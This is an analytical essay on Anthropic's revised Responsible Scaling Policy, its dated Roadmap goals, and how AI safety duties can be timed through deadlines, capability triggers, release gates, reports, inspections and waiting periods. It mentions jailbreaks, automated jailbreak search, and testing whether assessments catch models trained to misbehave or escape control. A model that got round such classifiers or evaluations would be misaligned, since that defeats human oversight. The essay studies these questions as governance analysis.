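Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0, which replaced the old policy in February 2026. On the day version 3.0 came out, he published a personal account of the old policy's effects. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, so he had a reason to stress the old policy's faults. But he was also criticising a design he had promoted himself, and he credited it with a good deal.

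Karnofsky's main example of success is resistance to *jailbreaks*, ways of wording a request so that a model gives help it should refuse. Anthropic's researchers developed classifiers, separate programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. According to Karnofsky, they prioritised this work largely because of the policy.

Engineers had to fit the new classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to handle complaints about harmless requests that the classifiers had blocked, decide which customers should have exemptions, and make sure that partners offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same checks. These people worked in different departments, had other priorities and did not always agree about what was dangerous. With a public target, they all knew that the company's leaders wanted the work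 done, and a senior official followed decisions that might endanger it. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have become as resistant to these jailbreaks without something very like the policy.

He is much less sure that it was the best use of so much effort. The strongest classifiers covered a narrow set of subjects, and he wonders whether moderate resistance across a wider range would have been better. He also concedes that the researchers might have done something more useful.

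### The duller side of security

Model weights are very large files, so copying them takes time. Limiting how fast data can leave a company's systems gives the company more time to notice a theft. For example, a hypothetical two-terabyte file would take about 33 minutes to copy out at one gigabyte per second, but about 23 days at one megabyte per second.

Karnofsky says the ASL-3 security target led to a concerted company-wide effort on a handful of measures, especially limits on outgoing data. Anthropic also built up its security capacity faster than it would have otherwise. He considers the limits a reasonable bet, but he worries that the focus on them, and on model weights in general, caused Anthropic to underinvest in the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against all kinds of attack. The Energy Department's laboratory had a similar imbalance in 1999, with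 an excellent firewall and dozens of missing patches.

ASL-3 was triggered by capability and had no date, but attention still seems to have narrowed to what the target named, much as Section 404 drew internal auditors towards the accounts. Removing a target's date therefore does not remove the risk of narrowing attention.

The trigger may have acted like a date in one respect, because each new model came closer to it and staff could feel time running out even though nobody knew the day. Anthropic may also have had too few security staff to do both kinds of work under any policy. Karnofsky describes the underinvestment as a worry and gives no figures for it.

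Staff also disagreed about what the security target required. Some thought it required that even technical employees with authorised access to the weights be unable to steal them. Others thought it did not cover sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would probably have met this easier version even without the limits on outgoing data.

On 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic settled the question by changing a footnote. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, and now it excluded all sophisticated insiders. The company called this a minor revision. Karnofsky thinks stopping such insiders was unrealistic in the time available, and he may well be right. But the company relaxed the requirement in the month it fell due, and an outsider who relied on the original wording would have expected more protection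 than Anthropic provided.

### When the next level looked out of reach

The urgency did not carry over to the next levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5. Anthropic never defined these in much detail, but Karnofsky writes that people generally took them to mean protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant abilities within two years. RAND, a research institute, had judged that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible". In Karnofsky's view, Anthropic could either gamble on projects that would probably waste a lot of effort, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

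Temporal motivation theory predicts a loss of urgency here, because people may do very little work towards a target they believe is impossible, even if it matters a great deal. In the earlier example, an engineer with a 0.8 chance of finishing a repair had a motivation of 20 when 30 days remained. If the chance were only 0.05, the engineer's motivation would be 1.25 at that point and would rise to at most 5 on the last day.

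The next levels also put pressure on the people who judged the models. If they had found that a model crossed a higher threshold, the policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow its work, which would have badly hurt the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. Companies under Section 404 had a similar incentive, since those that disclosed weak controls were more likely to face penalties later.

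This pressure could matter more because test results were unclear. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Evidence on biological weapons was also ambiguous. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 when it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

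### Public goals with dates

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It removed Anthropic's promise to hold back its models until specified safeguards were in place, and instead required the company to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals, most of them with dates. Anthropic calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress.

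Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it failed to carry them out. The table shows what happened to the goals that fell due or ended by 19 October 2026, according to the Roadmap and *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of the old wording.

| Goal | Original date | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
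| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, with no new dated goal |
| Complete the first phase of a project on extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as complete on 8 July |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
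| Automate the search for jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic gave a reason for each change to the goals in the table and even logged the correction of a mistyped date. No goal disappeared silently, unlike nearly a third of firms' emissions targets for 2020. Outsiders can examine Anthropic's reasons, but mostly have to take its word for what its staff did.

The project on extreme security explored how Anthropic could do its main work under very strict protection, including on networks cut off from the outside. The first phase called only for an inventory of what the company would need and a rough analysis of the cost and time. On 5 May, ten days before the phase was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months. It wanted the staff to work on a broad programme of ordinary security improvements, which it expected to make the company safer. It had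 also begun to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within the next year or two.

If that account is accurate, Anthropic corrected the imbalance that worried Karnofsky, and keeping to the date would have distorted its safety effort. But a company that was about to miss the date could have given the same explanation. The programme that received the staff is not due until July 2027, and its target is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements. Outsiders don't know how many people moved or what they fixed in those months.

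When the new date came, Anthropic reported that it had built prototypes and made the inventory, but had not given much attention to the physical security controls in the original plan, "in favor of other work". In the same update it added the physical security of data centres to the broader programme, so it may simply have postponed some of the missing work.

### A report with nothing dated after it

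Many customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of the data they send to Claude. These agreements protect sensitive information but make it harder for Anthropic to detect misuse. In February, Anthropic promised to produce a report by 1 April on how to improve its rules. Within six weeks of finishing the report, the company would either set a new goal or announce that it would not set one.

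Anthropic finished the report three days early and announced on 5 May that it would set no new goal. It said it had begun a major project to change how it kept data for certain future models, and that other internal processes would keep the project moving without a public date.

This was exactly what Anthropic had promised, and a public deadline may add little to a project that managers already support. But only the report had a deadline, and the report was useful only if it led to better practice. If the project stalled, Anthropic would have no set date by which it had to say so, and the project could lapse without anyone outside the company noticing. The later Roadmap entries, which run to 19 October, don't mention data retention.

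### Finding jailbreaks faster

Anthropic runs a *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. One of the company's goals was to build an internal method that could do at least as well as all the participants together. According to Anthropic, its automated system attempted eight of the bounty's questions against three generations of classifiers. It beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and equalled it in the other. The system took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

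This is the most convincing success on the Roadmap, because Anthropic set a test in advance and reported numbers. The company had expressed only moderate confidence in succeeding, so the goal does not look easy. It also finished almost three months early, which doesn't fit the usual rush before a deadline.

The result still calls for caution, partly because Anthropic both designed the comparison and judged it. It tested classifiers for biological weapons, although the original goal also named chemical weapons. Even after the system is built, each new classifier has to be attacked and its weaknesses repaired. Anthropic removed the goal from the Roadmap after completing it, and did not replace it with a dated goal for those repairs.

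The need for that continuing work soon became obvious. In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for them. The automated attacks may have helped reveal this, though Amodei did not say so in the passage that Johnson (2026) quotes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

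### The retired alignment goal

Claude's Constitution is a document that describes the character and principles Anthropic wants Claude to have. The goal due on 1 October 2026 combined several duties concerning it:

- keep the public version up to date
- check a sample of Claude's training data and rewards for serious conflicts with it
- assess the behaviour of new models, partly with *interpretability* methods, which examine what happens inside a model
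- test the company's own arguments that its models are safe, for example by checking whether its assessments catch models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave.

On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal. It reported that it had kept the public version current and made interpretability an important part of its assessments. It had tested its safety arguments, but less extensively than intended. It had stopped routinely running the check on training data because the check had found nothing that existing reviews were missing. A recent repeat on another sample found nothing either.

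Stopping a check that only duplicates another can be good management. The Air Force could have saved months of work in 1999 by dropping checks that hardly mattered. Anthropic also tried the check before giving it up, and said so openly.

But a clean result is weak evidence when the fault is rare. If a random sample of 1,000 items contains no faults, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. In a training set of a million items, that would be 3,000 faulty ones. Anthropic did not give its sample sizes. Its check also looked for conflicts that Claude could detect, so it could easily miss a problem that Claude could not recognise. A second check is also valuable partly because it may catch a fault in a year when the ordinary reviews fail.

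Anthropic had already changed another part of this goal in July. It had originally promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal change. It then "clarified" that the 90 days begin when it deploys a model trained on the new text, whether inside the company or to the public. If it revises the text on 1 March and first deploys such a model on 1 July, the publication deadline moves from 30 May to 29 September. The change is sensible in that no deployed model follows the new text before 1 July, but the public may wait four months longer to read it.

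After Anthropic retired the goal, alignment was the only one of the Roadmap's four areas without its own dated goal. Anthropic kept the 90-day promise and said it would publish more about which alignment goals are useful. Another goal, to record and monitor all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, partly overlaps with the retired one. The day it retired the alignment goal, Anthropic added two policy goals, a proposal on outside evaluators due on 15 December 2026 and a framework on the pace of AI development due a month later. It can meet the second by publishing an explanation of why it has no proposal.

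### Can embarrassment do the work of a binding promise?

Karnofsky defends the change by first noting that it is hard to predict what will be safe. A binding promise helps if the people who wrote it foresaw the right action. If they didn't, staff may follow its letter without achieving its purpose, or spend a lot of effort for little reduction in risk. He thinks most of the old policy's force came from everyone knowing that the leaders had publicly backed a goal. Missing a public goal would still embarrass the company and count against people in their performance reviews. He accepts that it is an open question whether this will work as well.

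He also argues that a pause by Anthropic alone would do little good, because rivals would treat it as an opportunity and the company would look alarmist without strong evidence of danger. Anthropic adds that some safeguards at the higher levels may be impossible without help from governments or other developers. It could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

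The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. Anthropic promises to make a good argument that a release is justified, but it also decides whether the argument is good.

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI included the change in a list of criticisms of Anthropic. He objected that the company had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility, and he listed decisions that had cost it money. For example, *I take responsibility* (Constantin 2026) reports that Anthropic had its Mythos models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their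 use in cyberattacks.

The two sides disagree less than it seems about how binding the old policy was. Anthropic could always revise it, and Karnofsky writes that no frontier company would pause for long because of such a policy. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. If he is right about pausing, the company has given up a protection that would probably have failed when it was most needed.

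In this defence, Karnofsky expects embarrassment to make Anthropic meet its public goals, but embarrassment should then also have put some pressure on the company to keep a public promise to pause, even if it could legally break it. If embarrassment was too weak to make Anthropic keep a promise that was hard to keep, it will probably secure only goals that are fairly easy to meet. The goals on the Roadmap so far have been projects, reports and checks, and none has required Anthropic to delay a model. They may be a good way to get achievable safety work done, but they do not replace a rule about what happens when the work is not ready.

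Anthropic's position is a little like that of the students who set their own proofreading deadlines and got middling results. But the students had to pay for each day they were late, whereas Anthropic can move a date by explaining why. On the other hand, Anthropic's security priorities changed, while the students' texts stayed as important as they were when the experiment began. A binding date in May would have made Anthropic finish an inventory it considered less useful than other work.

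*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met its policy's threshold for AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build. In its view, its newest released model had not met the threshold. The statement fits Karnofsky's prediction that the company would find it easier to be frank about risk once an unwelcome conclusion did not force it to stop. The critics can reply that meeting the threshold was easier to admit because it no longer committed Anthropic to a pause.

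Anthropic then chose to slow down. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical staff were moving from work on more capable models to safety projects. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers now need to slow down enough to steer safely, and proposed laws that would apply to all of them.

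This was probably a larger shift of effort towards safety than any change on the Roadmap, yet no dated goal there required it. It shows that a company can make an expensive choice without a binding commitment, at least while its chief executive favours it. Without such a commitment, though, the same people will also make the next choice. Amodei said that Anthropic could extend the delay if it was "not satisfied" with its progress by January, but Johnson's report gives no test for this. The company will also have to decide whether the 100 staff stay on safety work once pretraining begins.

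## Which AI safety duties should carry a date

Anthropic has delayed training its next model until January 2027 to strengthen security and improve alignment, but it is not certain to achieve either by then. A company can also tie a safety duty to a model's capabilities, the next release, a regular report or an unannounced inspection. It can also promise people and money instead of a result.

### Why calendars fit AI badly

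A company that sets a safety date a year ahead has to guess what its models will be able to do by then. METR's usual measure of ability is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The latest estimate, from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, has the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. Growth over t months is then 2^(t/3.6):

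- about 1.8-fold in three months
- about 3.2-fold in six months
- about tenfold in a year.

Public models can now handle tasks of up to 27 hours. If that limit keeps growing tenfold a year, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, a year from now.

The rate of capability progress can change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment which found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A company that had relied on the earlier rate and expected to need a safeguard in twelve months would need it in about six, with a range of four to nine.

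The level of ability is harder to estimate than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is more than four months of progress, so even someone who knew the growth rate exactly could be wrong by months about when a model would reach a given threshold.

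Test results may also overstate what models do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October. If Naam is right, a date based on METR's trend could come too early, and a company might neglect other work to build a safeguard it doesn't need yet. But a date based on slower growth will come too late if METR's trend is the better guide.

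### A conversion that has an end

Deadlines suit some AI safety work. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies brought forward their own move to *post-quantum* cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, to the first half of 2027. They said the weaknesses did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards.

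A conversion of this kind has four main steps:

1. List every system, key and certificate that depends on the old methods.
2. Install the new methods, and check that suppliers' and customers' systems can use them too.
3. Replace old keys and re-encrypt stored data that still needs protection.
4. Turn off the old methods.

The job is finished when no system accepts the old methods. Both ends of a connection have to support the new ones, so a shared date helps companies plan together. The standards already exist, whereas companies preparing for the EU's high-risk rules were waiting for theirs. Outsiders can connect to a company's public servers to see which methods they accept, but they can't check internal systems this way.

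The date still has the usual drawbacks. Engineers who know where the encryption keys are probably also do much of the patching and monitoring, so the conversion could take them away from that work unless the companies add staff. Managers may leave an old method running for a few customers who can't switch, much as windowing left a fault that someone had to remember to fix by 2020. Moving to new methods also won't protect encrypted data that an intruder has already copied.

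The companies withheld the names of the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't judge whether mid-2027 is soon enough. But the case for some date is strong, because the work can be finished and the need for it doesn't depend on how the next model performs.

### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* is a duty that applies once a model reaches a certain capability. A complete one names a dangerous ability, a test for it, the safeguards the company must then have, and what the company will do if those safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic's ASL-3 was one such commitment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei now wants a law that would block models at certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

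A trigger should reduce both wasted early work and dangerous delays. It also limits decay, since the question comes up again with each new model. But staff may still concentrate on the ability specified in the trigger, as Anthropic's experience suggests.

The company also needs time to build the safeguards, so the trigger has to come well before the danger:

warning level = danger level / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

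The lead time is the longest gap between tests plus the time needed to build the safeguards. With tests every three months and four months of building, the lead time is seven months. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, it could grow almost fourfold in that time, so work should start when ability reaches about a quarter of the dangerous level. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, work would have to start at about a fifteenth of that level.

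A trigger still requires a forecast, but only over the lead time instead of a year or more, so there is less room for the forecast to be wrong.

It also needs a good test, and these are getting expensive. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of expert work. Time horizon is also only loosely related to any particular danger, since a model might help someone make a biological weapon long before it can complete a programming task that takes a person a month.

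A company that expects an unwelcome result has a reason to delay the test, use a weaker version of the model or make little effort to get the model's best performance. This suggests setting a deadline for the test instead of the safeguard. If the company misses that deadline, it should have to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, so that it gains nothing by waiting. This advice is an inference, although Open Philanthropy's treatment of missing egg figures follows the same logic. The time between tests also matters, as Anthropic found that testing every three months led to rushed work.

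### Making the launch wait

A release gate ties safety work to the launch date, which managers already care about. If a company can't launch until that work is done, the people pressing for the launch have a reason to find staff for the safety work.

California's SB 53 contains a mild version. Before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, a developer must publish a report on its capabilities, limitations and risk assessments, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. This rule only requires the report, so a company could in principle publish worrying results and launch anyway. Anthropic's current pause on general releases is stricter, because it lasts until the misuse classifiers improve.

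A gate makes a lapse less likely because a launch is hard to miss. However, it puts launch pressure on any unfinished safety task, which encourages people to rush the work or interpret the rule leniently. xAI, for example, decided that its honesty gate did not apply to a coding model.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to gates that depend on a *safety case*, an argument that a model will not cause harm or escape control. Thieves could steal dangerous research ideas from a company with poor security even if it never released the model. Westover compares waiting for a dangerous deployment to braking only near a cliff edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thought. The most serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Under commercial pressure,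 auditors might approve dangerous work on the basis of weak arguments.

These objections are much stronger against a gate that requires a model to be safe overall than against one that requires a classifier to block a sealed set of attacks. The narrower gate is easier to enforce but misses any danger the attacks don't cover. Companies can use gates for work they know how to check, but passing such a gate is weak evidence that a model is safe in general.

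### Reports at fixed intervals and after incidents

California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both combine recurring reports with duties triggered by events. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. The table gives the code's times as published in July 2025. The California times come from AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, Mayer Brown (2025) and Goodwin (2025). California's duties with longer times apply only to large developers.

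| Duty | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Review the safety framework | Every year, publishing changes within 30 days | At least every 12 months |
| Report on a new model | Before deploying it | Normally by the time it goes on the market |
| Report on risks between releases | Every three months for internal use, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | At least every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions |
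| Report a serious incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

New York's RAISE Act, which also requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that amendments brought the Act into line with California's law and that New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

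The main difference in timing is that New York allows 72 hours for an incident report. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this period as starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Suppose a company notices suspicious activity on 1 March and concludes on 22 March that it was an incident. New York's report is due on 25 March. If 1 March counts as the discovery, California's is due 15 days later, on 16 March. New York's shorter limit can therefore produce a later report, and starting the period at the company's conclusion gives it some reason to delay reaching one.

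Incident reports suit AI well because they don't require a forecast. Recurring reports counter decay and lapse, but their intervals are long for a field moving this fast. At METR's rate, the time horizon grows 1.8-fold between quarterly reports and tenfold between yearly framework reviews.

California's quarterly reports cover only "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of over $1 billion in damage. Companies may therefore give less attention to smaller harms. They can also submit the reports confidentially, according to the legislative summary reproduced by the law firm Sidley. The public may never notice a missing or careless report, so the state's Office of Emergency Services has to catch it. The long record of Section 404 suggests that a yearly report keeps people doing the work, but also shows that the report can be wrong.

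### Inspectors who may come at any time

Reports have due dates, so a company can neglect a continuing duty for months and catch up just before a report is due. Unannounced checks make such neglect riskier for the company.

Suppose inspectors visit an AI company twice a year on average, with a 1 in 26 chance of a visit each week. A team that stops reading its security logs for 20 weeks then has about a 54% chance of a visit during the gap. If the inspectors came on the same known day every year, the team could stop for 20 weeks and resume before that day, with no risk of a visit during the gap.

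The nearest current example in AI is the embedded evaluator, an outsider with roughly the same access as an employee. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and he wants a law requiring them at all frontier companies. Parekh (2026) explains in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei modelled the idea on how bank supervisors work.

An evaluator who stays in the building can see work that leaves no record and notice when a check is skipped. The unannounced hospital inspections give some support for this arrangement, because deaths fell slightly but only while the inspectors were present. But hospital wards and AI laboratories are very different, and evaluators who spend years among the same colleagues may become less willing to criticise them. Staff may also focus on whatever the evaluators look at most often.

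### Setting aside people and computing power

Setting a minimum level of resources protects a continuing duty directly. In the earlier ten-person example, work on the duty would have continued if the manager had not been able to move its six staff. For AI companies, the scarce resource is often *compute*, the processing power they divide among research, safety work and customers.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the compute that companies spend on making models more capable. In their example, a company cuts this research from 64% of its compute to 19%, raises other research, including safety, from 4% to 11%, and uses most of the rest to serve customers. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in ability driven by AI doing its own research) by about a year.

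Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, used an economic model to ask who should give up compute for safety research. In Gan's main case, taking compute from customers, mostly early on, reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. Taking compute from capability research as well lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point under the rules Gan tested. The results also suggest that committing a fixed share of compute in advance has little downside, even before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. The exception is when that research also makes models more capable.

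These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions about how much safety research reduces risk, which is the hardest part of the model to know. They are useful for comparing policies within the model, but they aren't forecasts.

A minimum also guarantees only how much a company puts in. The company could meet it by relabelling ordinary research as safety work or by giving the safety team tasks of little value. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports.

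Most of the advice about these forms rests on inference, though the evidence is better for some than for others.

| Form | Should reduce | Can add | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Late starts on work that can be finished | Displacement, hurried work, decay | Good evidence on timing, disputed evidence on quality |
| Capability trigger | Work done too early or too late, decay | Narrowing, delayed or weak tests | One company's experience, otherwise inference |
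| Release gate | Displacement by launches, lapse | Hurried work, generous judgements | A few disputed AI cases |
| Recurring report | Decay, lapse | Narrowing, routine paperwork | Long experience with company accounts |
| Unannounced check | Decay, last-minute catching up | Narrowing to what inspectors watch | One large hospital study, with a small effect |
| Minimum resources | Displacement | Waste, relabelling | Models and inference |

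### One promise written four ways

A hypothetical company wants to protect its model weights from theft. On 1 January, its best model has a time horizon of 10 hours. Its security staff think a model with a horizon of 40 hours would need much stronger protection, which takes four months to build. The company expects the horizon to double every six months, reaching 40 hours at the end of December. The horizon actually doubles every 3.6 months and reaches 40 hours around 7 August.

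The company tests its models at the end of each quarter. The table shows how a date, a trigger, a gate and a continuing duty would each work over the year, with two versions of the trigger and two of the gate.

| Promise | Building starts | Protection ready | Weeks the dangerous model is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date: ready by 31 December | 1 September | 31 December | 21 |
| Trigger at 40 hours | 30 September | 30 January | 25 |
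| Trigger with a warning level of 18 hours | 31 March | 31 July | 0 |
| Gate before release | 7 August | 7 December | 17 |
| Gate before training | 7 May | 7 September | 0, but the model is four months late |
| Continuing duty | 1 January | No fixed day | Unknown |

With the date, the company keeps its promise but still leaves a dangerous model poorly protected for 21 weeks. The plain trigger does even worse, because the June test shows 32 hours, which is under the limit, and the next test isn't until the end of September.

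The company got the warning level of 18 hours by putting its own mistaken forecast into the formula. The model only just reached that level in the March test, and the protection was ready a week before it was needed. This was partly luck, because a slightly weaker result in March would have postponed the work until the June test and left the weights exposed for 12 weeks. But a warning level can work despite a forecast error that makes the date-based plan fail.

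Thieves can copy a model's weights as soon as they exist, so the gate for this risk has to come before training rather than before release. The table assumes that training takes three months, so the company must foresee in May that the new model will cross the line. Anthropic's current delay is partly such a gate. Parekh reports that the company postponed pretraining to better secure its weights as well as to improve alignment.

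Under the continuing duty, the security team patches vulnerabilities all year, and hired testers try to steal a dummy file on unannounced days. By August the team may have fixed many ordinary weaknesses, but urgent repairs can keep delaying the four-month building project because nobody has to finish it. The continuing duty is the only promise that still requires patching in the following year.

The company would do best to combine these forms of duty. Work on the protection can start when a warning level is reached, and it then needs a completion date because it is a finite project. If the work runs late, a gate delays training until it is finished. Afterwards, a continuing duty keeps the protection up to date.

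California's law counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The EU code counts the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and requires an initial report within five days. A Californian company not bound by the code might therefore not have to report a theft until someone was hurt.

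### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's November essay also proposes a waiting period for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build their successors. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this period could grow.

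The wait starts when a model finishes training, so a company that trains models faster has to wait more often. Applying it doesn't require anyone to judge whether the model is safe. During the wait, staff can use the new model for safety and security work, which gives those teams a head start they have often lacked at past launches.

A waiting period would probably slow AI progress only modestly. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate the effects.

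| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 60–90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Wait of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| Wait of 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
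| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |

Both sets of estimates come from models by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The six-week pause in pretraining causes an even shorter delay because other research continues, though Lifland thinks the figure is a little too low.

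Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait almost indescribably inadequate. Even if superintelligence were six generations of models away, one 14-day wait per generation would add up to only 84 days. Amodei defends small steps on the grounds that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even six weeks is a lot to give up.

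Lifland's group thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. It still supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. On these estimates, the waiting period would slow AI development only slightly, but it is more promising as a way to protect time for testing.

A waiting period doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the time. It ends on a set day whether or not the safety tests are finished, so the tests won't matter unless use of the model also depends on them. Someone also has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable, and a company could make a series of improvements that are each too small to trigger the wait. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait would apply to every improvement, which he calls generous. Checking compliance would also require knowing what the company's computers were doing, since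 it could otherwise use the new model secretly.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had objected to Amodei's September essay, arguing that the AI industry should not police itself and that Anthropic was winning the race. The November proposal partly answers these objections by giving government the power to block models and lengthen the wait. But Anthropic's own 14-day wait remains a voluntary experiment, which the company can end when it likes.

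### OpenAI's moving limits

OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Its two main principles are that the limits should be "evolving" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

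This is a series of capability triggers, each followed by a gate. The two principles contain no numbers, but OpenAI suggests measuring progress by *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better.

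Perplexity is attractive because it gives a single number for any text the testers choose, without timing human experts. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued on 4 December that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success at tasks. A model can become much better at such tasks without predicting text any better, so it could become more dangerous while staying within the limit.

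Downes objects more bluntly that the proposal amounts to saying "there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because limits may have to change as people learn which abilities are dangerous and which safeguards work. But several developers have already weakened promises to pause as their models approached the danger levels, and a limit designed to change would make this easier. One possible remedy is to let developers tighten a limit at once but require them to wait, say, six months and get an outside body's approval before loosening one. At METR's current rate, the time horizon would roughly triple during that wait, so a company would have to request a looser limit well before its models reached the existing one.
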